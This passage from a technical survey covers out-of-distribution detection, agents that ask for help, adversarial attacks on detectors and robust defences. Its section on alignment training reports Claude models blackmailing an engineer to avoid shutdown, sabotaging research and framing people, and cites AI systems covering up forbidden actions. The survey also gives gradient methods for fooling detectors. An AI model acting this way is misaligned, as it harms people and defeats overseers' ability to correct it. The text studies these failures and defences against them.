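| ImageNet without similar classes | 75.7% | 74.9% | 69.8% | 70.4% |

A network trained to be cautious on noise also became more cautious on house numbers, but not on photographs of objects or rooms. The effect also depends on which images the network is trained to classify. When Hein and colleagues trained a network on house numbers instead, CEDA reduced the FPR95 for classrooms from 32.4% to 8.4%. They observe that confidence is harder to reduce on images structured like the training images.

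The method had little effect on accuracy. The error rate stayed at 8.87% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 32.0% to 32.7% on CIFAR-100. But a gradient search near the noise images brought the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence back up to 98.5%, so Hein and colleagues also developed a version that includes such a search in training.

Varied photographs make better outliers than noise. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) trained several methods with 300,000 random images as outliers. Outlier exposure reduced the average FPR95 across six OOD sets from 51.1% to 11.7% for a CIFAR-10 network and from 77.2% to 60.2% for a CIFAR-100 network.

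They also tested adding a "none" class that the network learns to assign to outliers. It did better, with an average FPR95 of 5.7% for CIFAR-10 and 27.5% for CIFAR-100. Rashid and colleagues point out that the system can then use this class's probability as its score, and that training on outliers shapes that probability directly.

These averages probably overstate how well both methods work. Two of the six OOD sets are artificial noise, which is easy to reject after this kind of training, and a broad collection of outliers may well contain images similar to those in the other four. The developer also has to remove familiar classes from the outliers, since including horses would train the animal classifier to assign low confidence to horses.

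Blurred or otherwise damaged images of familiar objects can also cause problems, because they may resemble the outliers. Rashid and colleagues measured calibration, or how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy, on damaged CIFAR-10 images. As the damage increased, calibration worsened most in the ordinary network, less in the one with a "none" class, and least in the one trained with outlier exposure. A developer who expects many blurry dogs may therefore prefer outlier exposure, even though the "none" class is better at rejecting cars.

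### An extra class for far-away inputs

Training on outliers doesn't prevent near-certain predictions on inputs with extreme values. A ReLU network trained this way still consists of finitely many linear regions, so Hein and colleagues' theorem about scaled-up inputs still applies. Rashid and colleagues tested this with images of random noise multiplied by 10,000. For CIFAR-10, outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 100%, the same as ordinary training. The "none" class averaged 20% over five training runs, and the error margin suggests that one run failed completely and the other four succeeded.

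Their own method, PreLoad, changes how the network computes the raw score of the "none" class. The ordinary classes keep raw scores that are weighted sums of the last layer's features φⱼ(x). The extra class uses the squares of these features:

z_none(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · φⱼ(x)² + b, with every wⱼ above zero

If the features grow by a factor of t, the ordinary scores grow by a factor of roughly t and the extra score by roughly t². Suppose the network has one feature, φ, the ordinary score for "horse" is 2φ, and the extra score, for "none", is 0.01φ² − 5. At φ = 20 the scores are 40 and −1, so the network outputs "horse". At φ = 1,000 they are 2,000 and 9,995, so it outputs "none".

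Rashid and colleagues prove that, as the input grows, the probability of an ordinary class cannot tend to 1. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class eventually becomes the most probable for almost every input, under a condition similar to the one in the theorem of Hein and colleagues. In the test with scaled noise, PreLoad had an FPR95 of 0% on all five datasets, whether the researchers trained the network from scratch or added the extra class to an already trained network and trained it for ten more passes through the data.

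The guarantee doesn't specify how far an input has to be from the training data for it to apply, and valid images have a limited range of brightness. On realistic images, the squared features seem to add little. PreLoad's average FPR95 was 6.0% for CIFAR-10 and 25.9% for CIFAR-100, both within the error margins of the plain "none" class. The squares could even hinder detection on some images, because unfamiliar content that makes the features smaller, as Kang and colleagues observed in several networks, also shrinks the squared term. Rejection then depends on what the network learned from the outliers.

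PreLoad is also less relevant to transformers, whose layer normalisation already keeps the raw scores bounded, as Rashid and colleagues note. Batch normalisation does not, because it uses fixed statistics from the training data and an extreme input can lie far outside them.

### Agents that stop or ask for help

An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions, such as a robot or a language model that uses software tools. Its training data may not determine the right action in a new situation. Suppose a robot has learned to make coffee on surfaces that were always clear, and now a vase is in the way. Nothing in the training data indicates whether breaking the vase would be bad, harmless or desirable. The developer can add vases to the training data but cannot anticipate every object.

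Some researchers therefore propose training agents to recognise unfamiliar situations, ask a person for help, and do nothing risky until the answer arrives. Because the agents would not need constant supervision, one person could look after many of them. This approach also would not assume, as learning by trial and error does, that the agent can recover from any mistake.

The idea has some theoretical support. In a mathematical model where some errors are irreversible, an algorithm can query a mentor for help and, over time, perform almost as well as the mentor while querying less and less often. Another algorithm uses a safe action, such as doing nothing, in place of a mentor, but its guarantee requires stronger assumptions.

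In tests, language model agents tended to carry on even when there was danger. Researchers added an instruction to the prompt telling the agent that it could quit, and should if it could not rule out harmful consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, safety rose by 0.4 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. The instruction takes almost no effort to try, but it requires the model to judge danger, which is a different task from judging whether a situation is unfamiliar.

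A dangerous situation may look familiar to the network. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always next to the right-hand wall during training, so an agent can learn to run to the wall instead of the coin. When the coin is moved, the agent may run past it, although everything on the screen is familiar. Sophisticated OOD detectors did poorly at recognising these levels. A simple rule that the agent should ask for help after a long time on a level did better. That rule works because the mistake in CoinRun wastes time. It could miss a mistake that doesn't, such as a robot knocking over a vase in its hurry to make coffee.

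Supporters of the proposal also accept that an agent with harmful aims could avoid asking for help. They intend the method as part of training, not as a way to catch such an agent after release. Stopping can be dangerous too, as when a car halts in the fast lane whenever it sees something new. The developer therefore has to choose a fallback for each kind of task.

### Which alignment training carries over

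When a language model's safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on a default that isn't necessarily cautious. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigated why some of Anthropic's Claude models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one test, a model working as an email agent learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models blackmailed the engineer.

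At the time, nearly all of Claude's training against harmful behaviour used ordinary conversations without software tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this training did not carry over to agents, and that the model fell back on what its original training text suggested an AI would do in such a story. They think it most likely learned this from science fiction, which often depicts AIs behaving badly. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

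They then trained Sonnet 4 on several kinds of additional data and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
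| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers got answers with explanations by giving the model extra instructions, such as to be transparent and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training. Training on examples of good behaviour without the reasons had surprisingly little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the tests.

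The advice data looks much less like the tests, because a person has the dilemma and the model only discusses it, without taking any action. The quality of the data mattered a great deal. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

A model trained on dilemmas like those in these tests can do well on them and still misbehave elsewhere. Such training did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader set of automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model whose training drew on the new methods.

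Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the model's default behaviour. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then on general conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not deal with blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Adding descriptions of unused software tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations also helped slightly.

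In related work, Anthropic trained models on different descriptions of the values they should have, then on identical examples of preferences about cheese. Each model applied the values from its own description to new subjects, such as art and transport. Models trained only on the description generalised less well. When models had first been trained on descriptions of this kind, training on simple conversations could also improve their behaviour in complex tasks with tools.

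These results are encouraging, but they come from a limited set of tests on one company's models, mostly small or older ones. Kutasov and colleagues cannot rule out situations where even their best models would cause harm. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also warns that people may become less able to catch such problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because more of the reasoning is not written down.

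Only some of the training that Kutasov and colleagues tried generalised to new kinds of situation, and the tests closest to the training data did not show which. A developer who wants to rely on trained caution should therefore keep several kinds of test situation out of the training data, and replace any that later training comes to resemble.

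## Why simple methods fail against a strong adversary

OOD detectors and cautious training reduce failures on inputs that nobody has optimised to fool the system. But a strong adversary can adjust an unfamiliar image until the system accepts it, and the adjustments can be too small for a person to notice.

### Attacking the score

The common detector scores for images are differentiable almost everywhere, so backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, can also compute how each pixel affects the score. An attacker can use these gradients in PGD, described earlier, to raise a car's score above the threshold τ. The system then passes on whichever animal the classifier names. An attacker can also lower scores to flood human reviewers with ordinary photographs, or to trigger a fallback when stopping is dangerous.

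The gradient has a simple form for several scores. For the energy score at T = 1, it is

∇S(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) · ∇zᵢ(x)

The attack therefore mainly raises the raw scores of the classes that the network already favours. For the Mahalanobis detector, the gradient is

∇S(x) = −2 · J(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Here J(x) contains the derivative of every feature with respect to every pixel, and μ_c is the nearest class mean. By following this gradient, the attacker moves the image's features towards that mean. If the score is an average over several networks, the attacker averages their gradients.

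Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked a Mahalanobis detector by making unfamiliar images look familiar to it and familiar images look unfamiliar. The network was a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD set. Familiar images typically had a distance of about 1,000, and unfamiliar ones about 2,800. A very small change to a photograph of an aeroplane, which is not a CIFAR-100 class, reduced its distance from 2,800 to 600. A similar change to a photograph of a crab, which is a CIFAR-100 class, increased its distance from 1,000 to 2,800.

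Networks trained to be cautious have the same weakness. The attacker can stop the reward network described earlier from abstaining by following the gradient of the predicted reward for "horse" until that reward rises above zero.

### How far undefended detectors fall

Stoica and colleagues attacked several detectors on CIFAR-10 classifiers with 40 steps of PGD to get a baseline for their own defence. The table gives the AUROC at three perturbation radii, averaged over six OOD sets. The boundary-distance score estimates how far an image's features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries.

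| Score | Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Raise OOD images | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
| Maximum softmax probability | Lower ID images | 68.4% | 48.7% | 27.9% |
| Energy | Raise OOD images | 55.2% | 22.9% | 3.2% |
| Energy | Lower ID images | 72.3% | 51.2% | 20.8% |
| Boundary distance | Raise OOD images | 69.5% | 43.5% | 17.9% |
| Boundary distance | Lower ID images | 76.2% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

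An AUROC below 50% means that the detector usually ranks the two groups in the wrong order. At 3.8%, it scores an altered OOD image as more in-distribution than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 96% of the time. Reversing the score would not help, because the detector would then tend to accept unaltered OOD images, and the attacker could send one of those.

Moving the threshold does not help much either. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the softmax score let through 92.6% of the altered OOD images at a radius of 2/255 and 99.99% at 8/255. A threshold strict enough to stop most of the altered images at 8/255 would also reject nearly all familiar ones. Keeping the threshold secret also gives little protection, because the attacker can push the score well beyond that of a typical familiar image.

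Random noise does far less damage. When Stoica and colleagues added noise to each unattacked image 25 times and used the median softmax score, the AUROC was 84.3%.

In these tests, raising the scores of OOD images did more damage than lowering the scores of ID images, but the reverse can also happen. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and a radius of 8/255, the energy score's AUROC was 5.2% when the attack raised OOD scores and 2.1% when it lowered ID scores. Some detectors, such as PRO, resist one direction better than the other. PRO changes each image to lower its score before judging it, which exposes unfamiliar images whose high scores drop easily. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a version of PRO kept an AUROC of 56.0% when the attacker lowered ID scores, but only 10.5% when the attacker raised OOD scores.

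### Earlier attacks and stronger networks

Researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2019, when *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues) tested ODIN, a detector that softens the softmax with a high temperature and adjusts each image slightly to raise the network's confidence. On unaltered images, ODIN caught more than 78% of every OOD set while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images. After an attack with a radius of 16/255, it missed between 97.4% and 99.8% of the images from four of the five sets. It missed only 4.2% of the fifth set, random noise, but this result depended on the network.

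Sehwag and colleagues used PGD to make the classifier assign a chosen label with high confidence. Because ODIN relies on confidence, this also defeated the detector, even though they did not attack its score directly. An attacker who wants a car classified as a horse therefore may not have to trade off fooling the classifier against evading the detector.

They also attacked a classifier trained to spread its probability evenly over the classes on artificial OOD images. It did better but still missed up to 47.5% of the altered images, depending on the set, even though the attack stayed close to each original image.

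A more capable network does not solve the problem. Fort's vision transformer separated unaltered CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images slightly better than people do, with an AUROC of 98.0% against about 96%. The following results are for a radius of only 1/255, which is one brightness step per pixel:

| Score | AUROC before the attack | AUROC after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 94.3% | 27.5% |
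| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP with class names | 94.7% | below 10% |

The relative Mahalanobis distance was the most robust method here, but its advantage mostly disappeared on images of house numbers, which are far out of distribution. Under attack, its AUROC on these images fell from 97.2% to 43.2%, while that of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance fell from 99.4% to 34.5%. Good performance on obviously unfamiliar images therefore doesn't show that a method can resist attack. Fort used a fairly simple attack of 30 steps on 128 images, so a better attack might have lowered the scores further.

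An attacker can sometimes succeed without access to the network's internals. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a commercial content-moderation service that returned only its output probabilities. They made small changes to groups of pixels, estimated the gradient from how the probabilities changed, and used it to make the service flag harmless images as objectionable. Attackers have also defeated the safeguards of language models.

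### When the attack ignores the detector

An attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists may only try to make the classifier mislabel a familiar image. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, tested whether 16 post-hoc detectors could detect such attacks. They attacked only the classifiers, then measured how well each detector separated the altered images from the originals.

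PGD with a radius of 4/255 made an ImageNet classifier misclassify 99.97% of the images. Twelve of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 6% on these images. The table compares PGD with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that moves an image across a decision boundary. The PGD radius for CIFAR-10 was 8/255.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool |
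|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 43.6% | 86.9% | 4.1% | 60.8% |
| Energy | 39.6% | 84.7% | 0.1% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.2% | 85.8% | 55.7% | 58.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.5% | 79.6% | 99.95% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 82.7% | 85.8% | 95.2% | 65.1% |

The difference between the attacks probably comes from where they stop. PGD keeps raising the loss after the classifier is already wrong, so the wrong class ends up with very high confidence and the image looks more familiar than the original. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, where two classes have similar scores and confidence is low.

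A detector can catch one standard attack almost perfectly and still offer little protection against someone who includes its score in the search. The Mahalanobis detector recognised almost every ImageNet image altered by PGD, but did no better than guessing against DeepFool. Neither attack was designed to fool the detector. Fort's attack was, and it brought a Mahalanobis detector below 50% on a different network and dataset with only a quarter of the ImageNet radius.

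### How small changes add up

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of these numbers and every weight has the same size w, though some are positive and others negative. An attacker who may change each number by ε raises those with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. All the effects then add up:

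chosen change in score = 3,072 · w · ε

Random noise of the same size also changes each number by ε, but in a random direction. Most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is only

random change in score = √3,072 · w · ε ≈ 55 · w · ε

The chosen perturbation therefore moves the score about 55 times as far as random noise of the same size. With w = 0.1 and a radius of 8/255, the chosen change is about 9.6 and the typical random change about 0.17. If a car's score is 5 points below the threshold, the attacker needs a radius of just over 4/255 to reach it. Random noise at 8/255 would have to shift the score by almost 29 standard deviations, which practically never happens.

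When the limit applies to each pixel, unequal weights reduce the adversary's advantage over random noise, because pixels with small weights contribute little. When the limit applies to the overall (Euclidean) length of the change, the advantage stays close to a factor of √n for any set of weights, where n is the number of input values. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, to change a linear classifier's label, noise in a random direction typically has to be about √n times as long as the shortest perturbation that does so.

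They extended the result to neural networks with nearly flat decision boundaries, and also considered an attacker who can only use a randomly chosen part of the input space. If that part has m of the input space's n dimensions, the shortest successful perturbation is about √(n/m) times as long as for an unrestricted attacker. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long. In tests on four networks for digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the average length was within 10% of this prediction, even with 1% of the dimensions.

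The flatness condition is strictest for completely random noise, and Fawzi and colleagues checked it mainly by looking at two-dimensional slices of the boundaries. They studied classifiers, but the same argument applies to an OOD detector wherever its boundary, the set of images whose score equals τ, is nearly flat.

Fort tested the effect of dimension on a detector more directly. The vision transformer takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, so the small CIFAR images have to be enlarged first. At a radius of 1/255, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell to 41.3% when the attacker could change all 442,368 values of the enlarged image, but stayed at 93.1% when the attacker could change only the 3,072 values of the original. The experiment used only 32 altered images, but it suggests that accepting only small images gives a system some protection. However, Stoica and colleagues attacked networks with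 3,072 input values, and the detectors still failed at larger radii.

### Why random tests miss the failure

The same geometry can make a vulnerable network look stable. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, reports that when researchers plot a classifier's decision boundary on a random flat slice of input space through a test image, the boundary usually appears far from the image, but in some other slices it passes close by.

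Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that a classifier can be accurate, withstand random noise and still be easy to attack at almost every point. In the simplest version of their model, each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The centres are a distance 2g apart, and the classifier assigns each point to the side of the midway plane on which it lies. For points spread evenly over the balls, they proved that:

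- the classifier's error rate is at most ½(1 − g²)^(n/2);
- the share of points that no perturbation of length d can push to the wrong side is at most ½(1 − (d − g)²)^(n/2), for d between g and 1 + g;
- a random perturbation of length up to d leads to an error with probability at most (1 − (g/(1 + d))²)^(n/2).

With n = 3,072, g = 0.1 and d = 0.2, the classifier gets at most about one point in ten million wrong. At least 99.99999% of points are open to attack, yet a random perturbation causes an error at most about once in 44,000 tries. The balls overlap heavily, but in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre. Most points are therefore about 0.1 from the boundary, which is within an attacker's reach, but random noise hardly moves them towards it. Sutton and colleagues also proved that the gradient of the loss points in the direction of the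 boundary, so an attacker can find that direction immediately.

The small gap between the points and the boundary hides the weakness. In a variant of the model where the two classes touched, random perturbations caused errors at a noticeable rate that hardly changed with the number of dimensions. A developer who tests with noise may therefore find problems in a classifier with no safety margin but miss them in one with a tiny margin.

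The model is much simpler than a real network, though Sutton and colleagues proved similar results for curved boundaries and other distributions. Their bounds for random noise also depend on a limit on the noise's total length. If the limit applies to each pixel instead, the total length grows with √n, and the probability of an error may not shrink in the same way.

They got similar results in experiments on real networks. They trained 45 networks, one for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, and searched along the gradient for the smallest change that caused an error. The search succeeded for between 70% and 99.8% of the correctly classified test images, depending on the pair. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations, each five times as long as the successful attack, to every vulnerable image. For most pairs, fewer than 5% of these images were misclassified even once. Training on noisy images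 had little effect on the networks' vulnerability, and large amounts of noise reduced their accuracy.

This is also why mapping a detector's scores by sampling can't establish an upper limit on them. Ten thousand noisy copies of one car may all score well below τ even though a few gradient steps would raise the score above it.

### The detector's own blind spots

A detector, like the classifier, is a function fitted to familiar images, and its training does not constrain the score it gives a carefully altered image of a car. Adding a detector to a classifier therefore adds another function whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is unconstrained.

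Post-hoc detectors also usually rely only on the classifier's features. A standard ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features, so many different images must share the same features, and no score computed from the features alone can distinguish them. Training determines which differences the features preserve, and an animal classifier's features may not preserve information about wheels if wheels do not help it tell horses from dogs. The attacker only has to make the car's features resemble a horse's, and can leave the wheels in the picture.

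Fort's aeroplane ended at a distance of about 600, well below the typical 1,000 for real CIFAR-100 images, so its features fitted the familiar classes better than those of most familiar photographs did. Richer features alone don't prevent this. CLIP, for example, was the least robust of the methods Fort tested.

Combining detectors makes the attack somewhat harder. Fort averaged the Mahalanobis distances of two networks and attacked the average. The AUROC at 1/255 was 68.7%, compared with 56.1% and 54.9% for the networks separately. With the relative Mahalanobis distance, the combination reached 78.6%. An attacker can include any number of differentiable scores in one search, and the defender benefits only if the changes that raise one score don't raise the others.

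Some researchers have instead built detectors for adversarial examples, assuming that these differ recognisably from natural images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten such detectors and bypassed all of them. Many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker did not know which detector was in use. The detectors relied on properties that adversarial examples do not need, so an attacker could remove those properties and still fool the network.

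### Why detecting an attack is almost as hard as resisting it

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting tampering in an image is closely related to classifying the image correctly despite the tampering, even though detection seems easier.

The proof concerns a classifier that may refuse to answer. It counts as robust on a photograph x of a horse, up to a radius ε, if it labels x itself as a horse and either labels every image within ε of x as a horse or refuses it. The first condition rules out a system that refuses everything. From any such system, one can build a classifier that always answers:

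1. Give the possibly altered image x̂ to the original system. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it does not refuse, and use the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved the horse photograph by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 must succeed, because the original photograph lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system does not refuse it. Any other image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the system must label it a horse. The new classifier is therefore robust on this photograph up to ε/2. By a similar argument, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

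Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 into a system with a refusal option that is robust up to ε. The system refuses any image within ε/2 of another image that the classifier labels differently. It refuses or mislabels every familiar photograph on which the classifier is not robust, so its accuracy on ordinary images can be much lower than the classifier's.

Tramèr uses the result to check whether published claims are plausible. On CIFAR-10, a detector with 90% robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255, but the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at that radius. Of 14 published detectors for adversarial examples, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed at the time. One of them was the original Mahalanobis detector, whose reported results implied 81% robust accuracy at a radius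 of 10/255, compared with 59% for the best classifier.

If these researchers' claims were right, they had made a breakthrough in robust classification without noticing. Tramèr thinks the claims were more likely wrong, because most of the researchers had tested only against fixed attacks that did not take the detector into account, and others later broke several of the detectors. One of the claims was that a detector for handwritten digits could withstand changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could often just replace a 3 with a real 8.

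The theorem still allows detection an advantage of a factor of two in the radius, which could matter in practice. It also doesn't provide a usable classifier, because searching every image within ε/2 is infeasible for a neural network. Someone could therefore accept a detector's results and argue that the implied classifier is more robust only because it uses unlimited computation. Tramèr doubts this, though the argument is empirical and not part of the proof. The construction needs no additional training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. On CIFAR-10, training on attacked images can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training set, so the remaining errors come from failing to generalise.

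The proof also requires a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure for adversarial patches, such as stickers on a road sign, does not have this property. The theorem also covers only altered versions of familiar images, which have a correct label to recover. An image of a car has no correct label in a classifier whose only labels are ten animals, so the theorem does not show whether a robust OOD detector for cars is as hard to build as a robust classifier.

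## Defences built for an adversary, and how to test them

A developer who expects a strong adversary can train the network on attacked inputs, combine the detector's scores on copies of the input with random noise added, or prove a limit on how far a small change to the input can raise the score. Each of these requires extra training time or computing power, or reduces performance on ordinary images. Researchers who re-tested published defences with better attacks found several much weaker than reported.

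### Training on attacked outliers

Outlier exposure and CEDA teach a network to be cautious on a collection of outliers, but not on slightly altered copies of them. Hein and colleagues addressed this with adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), which searches for the worst copy of each outlier during training:

loss = E_in[ −log p_y(x) ] + λ · E_out[ max_δ log maxₖ pₖ(x′ + δ) ]

Here x′ is an outlier and δ is any change that moves no pixel by more than ε. Each training step works as follows:

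1. Take a batch of familiar images and a batch of outliers.
2. Run PGD on every outlier to raise the network's highest class probability.
3. Adjust the parameters so that the network classifies the familiar images correctly and has low confidence on the altered outliers.

The search in step 2 makes training slow. With 40 PGD steps, each outlier requires 40 gradient calculations before the network learns from it.

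*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) tested ACET on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.01, which is 1% of the brightness range or about 2.5/255. Perturbing CIFAR-100 images within this radius to raise the network's confidence reduced the AUROC of an ACET network from 90.7% to 74.5%, and that of a network trained with outlier exposure from 92.4% to 11.0%. ACET's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.3%, compared with 90.7% for outlier exposure. ACET's protection did not extend far beyond the radius used in training, and its AUROC fell to 34.5% at a radius of 0.03.

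ACET does not defend against an attacker who makes a horse photograph look unfamiliar. ALOE, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, therefore attacks both familiar images and outliers during training. It alters each familiar image to increase the classification loss, and each outlier to move the prediction away from an even split between the classes. Chen and colleagues reported AUROC improvements of 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 46.6% on CIFAR-100. ATOM, a related method, attacks only outliers, but selects them from a large collection instead of sampling them at random.

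### Re-tests of these defences

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argued that the original tests of such defences were too weak. The ALOE researchers had used a radius of only 1/255, and others had attacked the classifier instead of the detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detectors' scores at 8/255. The table gives AUROCs averaged over eight OOD sets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. ATD is Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own defence.

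| Detector | No attack | Attack on ID images | Attack on OOD images | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ALOE with maximum softmax probability | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

The last column is the hardest test, since both groups of images can move towards each other. It matters in practice because a system usually has one threshold for all its users, and some attackers may want a car accepted while others want a horse refused.

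ATD trains a discriminator, a second network that estimates the probability that an input is familiar. The discriminator receives features from a classifier already trained on attacked images. A third network generates extra unfamiliar features. During training, ATD attacks the real images, both familiar and unfamiliar, but not the generated features, because attacking those too reduced robustness.

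ATD also scored lower in a later test. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, used CIFAR-100 as the only OOD set, attacked both groups of images at the same radius, and measured an AUROC of 37.1%, compared with the average of 69.3% in the table. They point out that the original OOD sets included handwritten digits, which raise the average because they look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs.

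*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2022) found similar problems with ATOM and ACET. The ATOM paper had reported almost perfect detection under attacks of radius 8/255. Under a better attack at about a third of that radius, ATOM's published CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of only 14.4% on CIFAR-100 images.

Retraining did not give consistent results either, so a developer can't assume that a robust result from one training run will carry over to the next. When Meinke and colleagues trained ACET with a different network and a different collection of outliers, its AUROC on attacked CIFAR-100 images was 4.0%, compared with 74.5% in the earlier test. A retrained ATOM network for CIFAR-100 resisted attacks moderately well, with an AUROC of 50.3%, but its accuracy was only 68.3%, nine points below an ordinary network's.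 Meinke and colleagues also judged that both methods would take far too much computation to train on ImageNet-sized images.

### Pulling altered features back

AROS, the defence that Mirzaei and Mathis propose, tries to cancel an attacker's changes inside the network. It needs no outlier images:

1. Train a classifier on familiar images altered by PGD, and keep its feature extractor.
2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, and draw unlikely points from it to serve as fake unfamiliar features.
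3. Pass all features through a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer that moves a feature vector z along a path defined by dz/dt = h(z).
4. Train a final layer to separate familiar features from fake ones, and use its output as the score.

The training loss in steps 3 and 4 encourages h to be zero at the training features, so that they stay in place, and to push nearby points back towards them. In one dimension, with dz/dt = −(z − z*), a deviation from the resting point z* shrinks to e⁻⁵ of its original size, or less than 1%, over the five time units that AROS uses. If the real layer behaved like this, a small shift in a car's features would have almost no effect on the score.

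With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, AROS had an AUROC of 88.2% without an attack. The AUROC was 80.1% under a 1,000-step PGD attack on both sets at 8/255, and 76.4% under the strongest attack tested. On ImageNet, an attack at 4/255 lowered the AUROC from 78.3% to 69.2% for textures and from 84.6% to 75.3% for plants and animals. AROS needs a large network and 200 training passes through the data with a 10-step attack on each image, followed by 100 passes for the later layers.

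These are by far the best results at 8/255 among the defences described here, but they come with no guarantee. The method relies on Lyapunov's theory of stability, which establishes that states within some region around a resting point return to it, but not that this region includes everything an attacker can reach. The training loss also only encourages the required conditions at the training features and can't enforce them elsewhere.

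Comparing partial versions of the system gives another reason for caution. Without the stability terms, AUROC under attack fell from 80.1% to 17.6%. With the stability terms but an ordinary feature extractor, it was still 56.7%, even though an attacker can usually move an ordinary extractor's features a long way. The layer may be correcting these large shifts, or it may be giving the attack misleading gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) raises the second possibility for networks of this type. A direct check would be to attack the same extractor without the differential equation and then test the resulting images on the full system.

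### Taking the median over noisy copies

Smoothing can be added to an existing detector without retraining the classifier. ROSS, the method of Stoica and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to 25 copies of an image and computes an ordinary detector score for each one. It then takes the median score M and the median absolute deviation D, which measures how much the scores vary. The final score is

S(x) = min(τ, M) + max(0, M − τ) · (1 + λ/D)

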